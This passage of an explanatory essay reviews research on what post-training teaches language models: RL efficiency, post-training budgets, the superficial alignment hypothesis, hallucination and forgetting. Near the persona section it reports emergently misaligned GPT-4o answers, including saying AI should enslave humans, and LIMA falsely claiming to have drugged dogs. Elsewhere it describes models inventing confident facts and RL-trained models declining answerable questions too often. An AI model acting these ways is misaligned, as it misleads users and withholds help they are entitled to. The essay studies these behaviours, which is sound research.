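The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same lack of information as a serious weakness. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits late in pretraining. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before its answer is graded, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Reinforcement learning then supplies at most 1 bit for all that text, so Ord estimates that pretraining provides between a thousand and a million times as much information for the same amount of computing.

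His figure for pretraining is probably too high. He checks it by assuming that GPT-4's weights can store about 30 bits for each of roughly a trillion parameters, then dividing the total by some 10 trillion training tokens. But Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which networks could store only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have stored about 0.2 bits per training token. Pretraining would still be about 2,000 times as efficient as reinforcement learning with 10,000-token answers.

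InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was also inefficient, even though its answers were much shorter. If pretraining supplied 1 to 3 bits per token and each reinforcement learning episode supplied 1 to 4 bits, pretraining gave roughly 800 to 10,000 times as much information for the same amount of compute.

Ord's numbers and the adapter results are compatible because reinforcement learning supplies little information, and sometimes a model needs very little. Ord acknowledges that one bit about whether an answer was right can be more useful than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum. He also notes that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit could raise them.

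How widely the learning spreads remains in dispute. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning gives a model depth in the tasks it trains on, but not the breadth that came from pretraining on every subject people write about. DeepMind's Atari programs became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The Olmo 3 results partly fit Ord's view, since reinforcement learning raised scores on competition maths and lowered them on chat. Morris and colleagues used only maths tasks, so their results don't test it.

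InstructGPT is a partial counterexample to Ord's worry. Its training data was almost entirely in English, yet it learned to follow instructions in other languages, though unreliably. A small amount of feedback can have a broad effect because a general habit, such as doing what the user asks, can apply to everything a model has learned. Ord's worry seems stronger for skills that the base model lacks, where there may be no general habit to bring out.

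Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's related arguments about cost, notes that little public data exists on how reinforcement learning scales. It also argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

### How budgets have grown

Developers have responded to the low return per operation by spending much more. InstructGPT's ratio of 1.6% is no longer typical:

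| Model | Training after pretraining, relative to pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.6% | PPO-ptx; about 0.25% without the pretraining text |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | All post-training, in GPU hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Over 10% | All post-training |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Over 100% | All post-training |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU hours of post-training out of 2.788 million in total. V3 also learned from answers written by DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose own training took additional compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, a share at least 50 times as large. For V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each of several fields, including maths, programming and web search. It then trained the final model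 on the specialists' answers and continued with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The training used more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts.

*Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the code editor company Cursor, says that post-training the model took more computing than pretraining had. It also says that Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model. Scores on Cursor's own coding benchmark continued to improve as training went on. Cursor doesn't say how much computing either stage used, so the ratio could partly reflect a base model that took relatively little computing to pretrain.

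The growth is even larger in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the reasoning stage of training typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. That is at least 100 times what InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took, and about what GPT-3's pretraining took. It was still 1% or less of the largest training run then, which exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

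The leading American labs rarely publish these figures. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that their improvements came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If that is right, OpenAI improved its main models for about 18 months without a new base model.

Operation counts probably understate how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. The model spends much of its time generating answers one token at a time, which leaves a lot of the hardware idle. In its 2026 cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as pretraining for the same number of operations.

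Most of this growth has been in training for reasoning, code and tool use, where a program can often check the result, so it doesn't show that teaching a model to follow instructions now takes more compute. It does make the selection account harder to apply to newer models, because a model trained with reinforcement learning for as long as it was pretrained has far more opportunity to learn something new.

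Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning's share of computing should rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to a series of training runs and found that the share should grow with the total budget, while at small budgets more pretraining is the better use of computing. Some of those models had only 20 million parameters, so applying the formula to the largest models is a long extrapolation. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most. In that model, better pretraining also increases the share of a fixed fine-tuning budget that should go to reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples.

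## What pretraining had already supplied

InstructGPT's training was too small to have taught GPT-3 most of what it knew. Supporters of the elicitation view go further and think that a pretrained model can already produce good answers to most requests, along with many other continuations, and that fine-tuning makes the good answers the default.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model picks up its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use when responding to users. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training.

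LIMA tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 examples from websites (mostly well-rated answers on the Stack Exchange forums, how-to articles and stories from Reddit), wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The requests covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. InstructGPT used about 13 times as many demonstrations, but LIMA's answers were so much longer that they contained more text in total, about 685,000 tokens compared with 555,000.

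People then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Bard's 58% and DaVinci003's 65%. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. The models also had different pretraining, which could explain much of the result against DaVinci003. People also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52,000 examples. This comparison is cleaner because both started from the same LLaMA model.

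More data of the same kind didn't help either. Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data, and ChatGPT's ratings of the models' answers stayed flat over a 16-fold increase. Filtering the data for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, each with one request and one answer, and in live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers added 30 conversations and retrained it from the start. It then failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse, so most of that ability must have come from LLaMA's pretraining.

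### A prompt instead of training

If fine-tuning only changes the model's default behavior, a good enough prompt should produce much of the same change. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first looked at what fine-tuning had changed. They had Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answer 1,000 requests. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

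The token the chat model produced was also the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models' choices differed most near the start of an answer, and mostly on words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Given a question about the smallest dog breed and an answer that began "Thank you for asking! The", the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first.

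These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. In a 100-token answer, the base model would have ranked a different token first about 22 times, and any of those tokens could have changed the rest of the answer. The test hides this because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's text up to that point. The test does show that the base model can supply the facts once it is given the opening of an answer.

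Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt to do that job, which they call URIAL. It has a general description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three sample requests with carefully styled answers, for a total of 1,011 tokens. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Developer's fine-tuned version |
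|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, two of the three base models beat their developers' fine-tuned versions. The base Mistral 7B also answered correctly that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the fine-tuned version answered that it had not.

However, the ratings don't separate strong models from weak ones well. GPT-4 was much more capable than a prompted Llama 2 70B but scored only 0.06 higher, at 4.80. Style also strongly affected the ratings. With ordinary examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18, and even its rating for factual accuracy was 0.6 points lower than with URIAL. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including the prompted ones, were weak at maths and programming, and they think such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

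### Learning to follow instructions without seeing any

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned base models in ways that would not be expected to teach them to follow instructions. In one experiment, they trained a model on the answers from LIMA's examples without the requests. The model could learn what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. They compared it with a model trained on the complete examples, using an automatic judge that corrects for answer length.

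The base Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of these comparisons, and the model trained on answers alone won 43.3%. Training without requests could not have taught the model to match answers to them, so the base model must already have been able to do so. The researchers tested this directly by measuring how often a model gives the right answer to a request a higher probability than a good answer to some other request. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the fully trained one 77.4%, so fine-tuning had not improved the matching. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives the recipe a low probability, perhaps because it gives further requests more probability, but it usually gives a good answer to an unrelated request an even lower one.

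Next, they trained models on a single narrow task and tested them on everything:

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Win rate against the fully trained model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Answers without requests | 43.3% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

When asked how the American states got their names, the models trained on poems, maths, recipes or code all tried to answer, while the chess model replied with a chess game. One of the answers wrongly derived Kentucky from a "Col. James Kent".

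Finally, they did no training at all and adjusted the base model's token probabilities with rules they had written by hand:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the next token and $x$ is the text so far. The first rule steadily raises the probability of ending the answer as the answer grows. The second penalises tokens already in the answer. The third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model often began refusals with them. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of the time, slightly more than after training on poems or maths. All three rules contributed, and without the first the model won only 10.4% of the time.

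The rules contain no information about recipes or history, so whatever the adjusted model got right came from pretraining. It still lost three-quarters of its comparisons with a model that had ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers had also tuned the rules on a separate set of requests. They print three of the resulting answers and call only one really good, though they say many of the others were more reasonable.

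### Exam results before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides evidence from a much larger model. On the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

The exam prompts included sample questions with worked explanations, which showed the base model what kind of text to write. With these examples in the prompt, RLHF did not raise the model's average score. The exams are a better test of knowledge than LIMA's or URIAL's evaluations because each question has a right answer and style doesn't affect the score. However, RLHF may have raised scores on some exams and lowered them on others, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can write a good long answer.

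### Measuring the shortest program

These results support the same hypothesis in different units: a number of examples, the length of a prompt, a handful of rules. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task, if the program can use the pretrained model for free:

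$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program with access to those weights. The length is in bits. Without a model, a program that solves school maths problems in plain English would presumably have to be very long, since it would need to contain a good deal of English and arithmetic. The information that the model holds about the task is the saving:

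$$I(T_\delta;\, \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways. Some contain a prompt to place before each question, others contain a few training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and the rest contain the weights of a small adapter such as LoRA. A program's length includes the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries.

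The programs compress text using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. An example that the model could nearly have written itself therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The researchers tested three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, mostly at the end of the main stage of pretraining. With no examples or further training, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about the length of a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, a gain of at least 42 points. The shortest programs in the study were generally prompts, which use a Python script of 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, the script made up most of it, and its compressed examples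 took up only 654 bits, or 82 bytes.

Gaining the last 6 points, to reach 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long. Even the largest programs did not do much better. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

Like the earlier count of bits, this measure doesn't account for practice, so a short program doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. But a prompt involves no practice, so if the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, the model could already solve most of these problems and only needed to be shown what kind of answer to write.

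### What post-training changes on this scale

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different points in training. With randomly initialised weights, the best program they found for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo solved 1.1% of the maths problems. With pretrained weights, the best program solved 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. On IFEval, the test of precise instructions, the pretrained model's best score of 68.5% required a program of 25 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further benefit.

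Post-training made it easier to reach the high scores that pretraining had made possible, which is close to what the elicitation view predicts. A user of the base model would have to supply hundreds of kilobytes of well-chosen data to get what a user of the finished model gets by asking.

Post-training also raised the best scores the model could reach, which fits the view less well. No program got the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% on the maths problems, but the finished model reached 82.8%. On IFEval the figures were 49.6% and 70.5%. Some of the gain probably came from new learning. But SmolLM3 also went through trillions of tokens of mid-training after the main stage of pretraining and before post-training, and its post-training data included material made for both tests, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from post-training in general. The researchers may also have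 missed better programs for the pretrained model.

### Scores that keep rising

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) replaced general preference ratings with tests that have right answers, such as maths and multi-step reasoning, and found that scores kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples. They describe the relationship as a power law, which means that each doubling of the data brings a similar proportional gain. If fine-tuning taught only a format, as the hypothesis holds, a few examples should have been enough. They also found that, after suitable post-training, models became much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that combine several facts. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Lambert makes a similar objection, according to Vergara-Browne and colleagues.

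Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't require a few examples to bring a model to its best possible score. On their definition, a model can reach a good score with little information and still need a great deal to reach an excellent one, which is what they found on GSM8K. I think this answers the objection logically but weakens the claim. They don't specify how short a program has to be, or how high a score, before adaptation counts as superficial. On this reading, the hypothesis is that much of a model's ability is easy to bring out, and it doesn't explain where the rest comes from.

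*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge differently, as only what a base model can gain from changes to its last layer, which turns the final vector into token scores. Such changes were enough to make a model safe and less toxic, but they left a gap on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that retraining the last layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that nothing makes the last layer special. Their response seems fair, but the split between tasks matches other results. URIAL's prompt was also weak on maths, and InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning hardly improved its TruthfulQA scores.

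Another objection is that the judges may reward style rather than ability. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues studied open models trained to imitate ChatGPT, and argued that such models pick up its style much more readily than its abilities. Lin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that factual answers depend on a strong base model, so it supports the idea that fine-tuning adds little knowledge. But it also weakens the evidence from LIMA and URIAL for that idea, because if people and GPT-4 reward a confident, well-organised answer, a high rating doesn't show that the base model already had the ability. The GPT-4 exams and GSM8K are better evidence because they avoid this problem.

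Fine-tuning can also hide an ability. Lin and colleagues cite a case in which training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a collection of language tasks cut its score on a set of reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. The score probably fell because the model had learned to give the short answers found in that collection without working anything out first, not because it had lost nearly all its reasoning ability.

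### Base models that have already read chatbots

A recent base model may follow instructions because its pretraining text included instructions with answers. Some developers add such data deliberately, and any web archive collected since late 2022 is likely to contain conversations with ChatGPT. If such a model can be made to act like an assistant, the result is less surprising and is weaker evidence of what models can learn from ordinary text.

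Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Llama 2's pretraining data contained instruction data, so they repeated their main experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included any. The results were similar. After training on answers alone, the OLMo model won 43.7% of comparisons, up from 4.7% for the base model. Some instruction data could still have entered its pretraining data by accident.

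GPT-3 is the clearest case, since its training data predates ChatGPT by years and so contains none of its output. It answered the code question about half the time, and a well-chosen prefix closed roughly half of its Elo gap with InstructGPT. So a model can learn a good deal about answering requests from text that people wrote for each other. The newer results, including those on program length, probably overstate how much a model learns about this from ordinary text.

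### What size adds

A network's size limits what it can learn in pretraining. Bai and colleagues trained assistants of several sizes, and report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the smaller ones did much worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and as well as before when it contained some.

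The result for the large models is what we'd expect if RLHF elicits abilities the model already has. Examples in a prompt show the model what to do, and RLHF seems to have made them less necessary without improving what the model could do with them. The small models' losses are harder to explain. Perhaps a small network has less spare capacity, so the changes that make it a better assistant disturb more of what it had learned. Large models can lose performance too, since plain PPO lowered the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's translation and reading scores even with examples in the prompt.

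Larger models also need less help. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that the benefits of modest measures such as prompting grew with model size. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 70B averaged 4.62 with one example, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 4.33 with three. Zhou and colleagues found 1,000 examples enough for their 65-billion-parameter model, but training the 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with at least 2,000. The experiments with tiny parameter updates showed the same pattern.

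The amount and quality of pretraining matter separately from model size. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B are about the same size, yet with the same prompt Mistral scored 4.63 and Llama 4.33. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that base models that could solve more test problems at least once in several attempts generally solved more after reinforcement learning.

### The assistant as a character

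On one account, an assistant is just one of the many characters a base model learns to write, and fine-tuning makes the model write that character by default.

Askell and colleagues' prompted base model was almost a literal version of this, since it continued the part of a helpful AI in their sample conversations. In a 2025 essay, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that no such AI existed then. The model could imitate a doctor or a pirate from thousands of examples, but it had to infer this character from a thin sketch and science fiction. Anthropic's 2026 work on persona selection generalizes the idea. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one.

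One of LIMA's failures shows what can happen when the character is only loosely defined. A user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking at night. LIMA replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before", and then discussed doses. LIMA had no such experience, but people on forums sometimes say such things, and much of LIMA's training data came from forums.

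Most of the evidence for elicitation fits this account equally well, because in both views the behaviour was already available. But if fine-tuning just brings out separate abilities and formats, training on one behaviour should mainly affect that behaviour and others like it. If fine-tuning selects a character, it should also bring out traits that tend to go with that behaviour in people's writing, even when the training data never shows them.

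Hewitt and colleagues' results on narrow training give only weak support to the character account. A model trained on poems might have learned to write as someone who does what they're asked, which would explain why it also writes recipes. But their three hand-written rules worked about as well without describing any character, so basic instruction following apparently doesn't need one.

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues separates the two views better. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw but didn't mention it. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. In a second version, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The answers contained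 the same kind of code, but the hostility almost disappeared.

Both versions taught the model to write insecure code, so it is hard to explain this difference if training only brings out that skill. The versions differed in the sort of person who would give such an answer. Someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, while someone who helps with a class is not. OpenAI researchers later found a feature inside the model that became more active after this kind of training and also responded strongly to pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters.

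The altered model still answered normally about 80% of the time on those questions, so the character appeared only some of the time. GPT-4o had also been through extensive post-training before the experiment, so the result shows how training can shift an existing assistant, and only indirectly how InstructGPT's 40 labellers first produced one. If the account also holds for InstructGPT, the labellers' rankings picked out good answers to 33,000 prompts and also gave GPT-3 evidence about the kind of writer who would produce them. That would help explain why it began to follow instructions in languages the labellers hardly used.

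## What scored answers teach that written examples do not

Written examples alone were not enough to match InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the SFT model 73% of the time, although the SFT model had gone through the demonstrations 16 times. The reason isn't obvious if fine-tuning mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

### Where imitation falls short

People can often judge an answer that they couldn't have written. Imitation trains a model to write like the labellers, while rankings can train it to write better than they do. The simulated robot's backflip is the clearest case, because nobody could have demonstrated it. The Reddit summaries are weaker evidence, since labellers probably took more care over ranking summaries than Reddit users took over writing them.

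Imitation also penalises good answers that differ from the example, such as a story that opens differently. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, calls this perhaps the most intuitive argument for reinforcement learning but doubts that it matters much, because supervised learning works well in practice.

Goldberg is more convinced by the argument that demonstrations only show what is right. A learner who sees only correct examples can infer a wrong rule if the teacher leaves out the cases that would expose it. If every "why" question in the demonstrations has a true premise, the model may learn that every "why" question deserves an explanation. A model that is scored on its own answers can learn otherwise, but only if it is asked "why" questions with false premises. When InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several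 theories, which suggests that its training included few such questions.

Finally, a model trained only on other people's text never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. Suppose it makes a mistake at one token in 1,000 and writes answers of 500 tokens. If it recovers immediately, an answer contains half a bad token on average. If a mistake spoils everything after it, the average is about 107 bad tokens, and doubling the answer length to 1,000 tokens more than triples that, to about 368.

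Language models usually recover better than this worst case, but they sometimes build on their own errors. In a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported on, OpenAI's John Schulman named continuing an earlier mistake as one cause of invented facts. Reinforcement learning scores what the model writes after a mistake, so it can reward recovery. This probably matters more for long reasoning than it did for InstructGPT, whose demonstrations were mostly a few dozen tokens long.

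### Copying facts the model does not know

Schulman's main argument was that written examples can teach a model to give confident answers to questions about facts it hasn't learned. Suppose an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". This teaches the model to state what it has learned if the fact was in its pretraining, but otherwise teaches it to produce a confident title without a basis for it. The labeller can't tell which is happening, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned. Training on another model's answers has the same problem, since the two models have learned different facts.

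Goldberg argues that reinforcement learning is necessary for questions that rely on the model's own knowledge. Invented answers are usually wrong and earn low scores, so in the long run the model should learn to rely on what it knows or decline to answer. The argument doesn't cover creative writing, or tasks where the prompt supplies the facts.

In InstructGPT's results, the SFT models invented facts less often than the models trained with reinforcement learning, which a reader of Goldberg's essay cited as evidence against the essay's argument. But those figures don't test the argument, because they come from tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt supplies the facts. TruthfulQA is a closer test, and nearly all the improvement on it came with reinforcement learning. However, it mostly tests popular misconceptions, which differ from gaps in knowledge.

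In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the half of the argument about imitation. They used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and simple factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded something. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different few-shot prompts and sampled many answers. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

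The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes, however, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly, down from 37.5% at its best stopping point. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. In a linear formula that fitted the results well, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each tenth of the training set that consisted of newly memorised facts.

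Training on unknown facts causes errors, mostly when the training goes on too long. Training on facts that the base model sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts it always got right, so leaving out everything uncertain isn't the best remedy.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) concludes that new facts learned in training interfere with stored facts that resemble them. A model trained to place a made-up city called Bergadena in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new name was a meaningless code, the model's answers about real cities were unaffected, even after many new facts. The harm may therefore not come from a general habit of making things up, since that habit should have caused errors with the codes too.

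### Rewarding "I don't know"

Whether a scored model learns to decline depends on the scores. Say a correct answer earns $a$, a wrong answer costs $b$, and "I don't know" earns $c$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right does better by answering only if:

$$p > \frac{b + c}{a + b}$$

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B with PPO under two such schemes. In both, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the threshold was zero, and the model guessed more often as the questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" scored 0, the threshold was 60%, and the model said "I don't know" more often on unfamiliar questions instead of guessing.

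Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline questions it cannot answer. In one experiment, researchers first checked which questions the base model could answer, then changed the written answers to the unfamiliar ones to "I don't know". The fine-tuned model declined unfamiliar questions and answered familiar ones. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour is therefore too strong, but imitation requires someone to find out beforehand what the model knows.

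Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared these options on one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. The figures are average percentages over four sets of factual questions, which the model had to answer from memory:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
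| SFT, with "I don't know" for questions the model failed 256 times | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, "I don't know" scored as wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, "I don't know" scored between right and wrong | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Plain imitation made the model much less truthful, as Schulman and Goldberg predicted. But reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong score also eliminated "I don't know" answers and raised the share of wrong answers by 10 points. Treating "I don't know" as better than a mistake reduced wrong answers in both methods, but reinforcement learning lost only about 1 point of correct answers, compared with 12 for training on relabelled examples.

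Scoring can also teach a model to decline too often. GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. If three answers are wrong and one is "I don't know", with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, the advantage is 1.73 for declining and −0.58 for each wrong answer. Many groups look like this early in training, and each pushes the model towards declining. *KARL* (2026) found that a model can end up declining so often that all the answers in a group are the same. The advantages are then zero and learning stops.

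InstructGPT had no explicit score for "I don't know". Its reward came from labellers, who may have been unable to check a claim and may have preferred a confident answer. Schulman acknowledged this weakness. He also acknowledged that a reward model trained on rankings doesn't measure how much more accurate one answer is than another.

Kang and colleagues show how much the reward model's reliability matters. They trained models to write short biographies, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one, as estimated by a reward model. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the facts were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with a reward model that was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and overrated claims about obscure people. The figure was 64% with a reward model trained on samples from the same base model. Because those samples were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects,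 this reward model had learned to give low scores when it was uncertain.

### What each method forgets

The two methods also differ in how they affect a model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task they ran dozens of versions of supervised fine-tuning and of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which they used with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal, especially after training on maths.

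The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict the loss. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0, \pi)\big]$$

This KL divergence averages over the starting model's answers, whereas the penalty in InstructGPT's training averages over the trained model's. In a toy task, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

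In the toy task, a small network had to label pictures of handwritten digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The network had also learned to recognise clothes, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, the network starts with a probability of 40% on "4", 10% on "8" and 50% on odd labels. Reinforcement learning rewards both even labels, so it tends towards 80% "4" and 20% "8", which keeps their original proportions. By the measure used in InstructGPT's penalty, this changes the network by 0.69 nats. If the written examples all use the label "8", imitation changes it by 2.3 nats to reach the same accuracy.

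The objection that Goldberg found unconvincing matters here. Demanding one particular good answer may not stop a model from learning the task, but it changes the model more than necessary, and other abilities suffer. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, and under some simplifying conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at whichever always-correct policy is closest to its starting point.

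For the toy task, the researchers could calculate the best possible examples for supervised fine-tuning, which were the set of fully correct labels closest to the starting network. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. So the examples matter more than the algorithm, and reinforcement learning does well because it trains on answers that the model already tends to give.

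Mukherjee and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, which might have protected old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also ruled out this explanation. In their experiments, the sparsity came from rounding and disappeared when they trained with higher numerical precision, but performance stayed the same.

### On-policy data

Training is on-policy when it uses answers that the current model has just produced. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, a study first released in October 2025, also concluded that on-policy data explains why reinforcement learning forgets less. They trained Llama and Qwen models on precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, in percentage points, where a negative loss is a small improvement:

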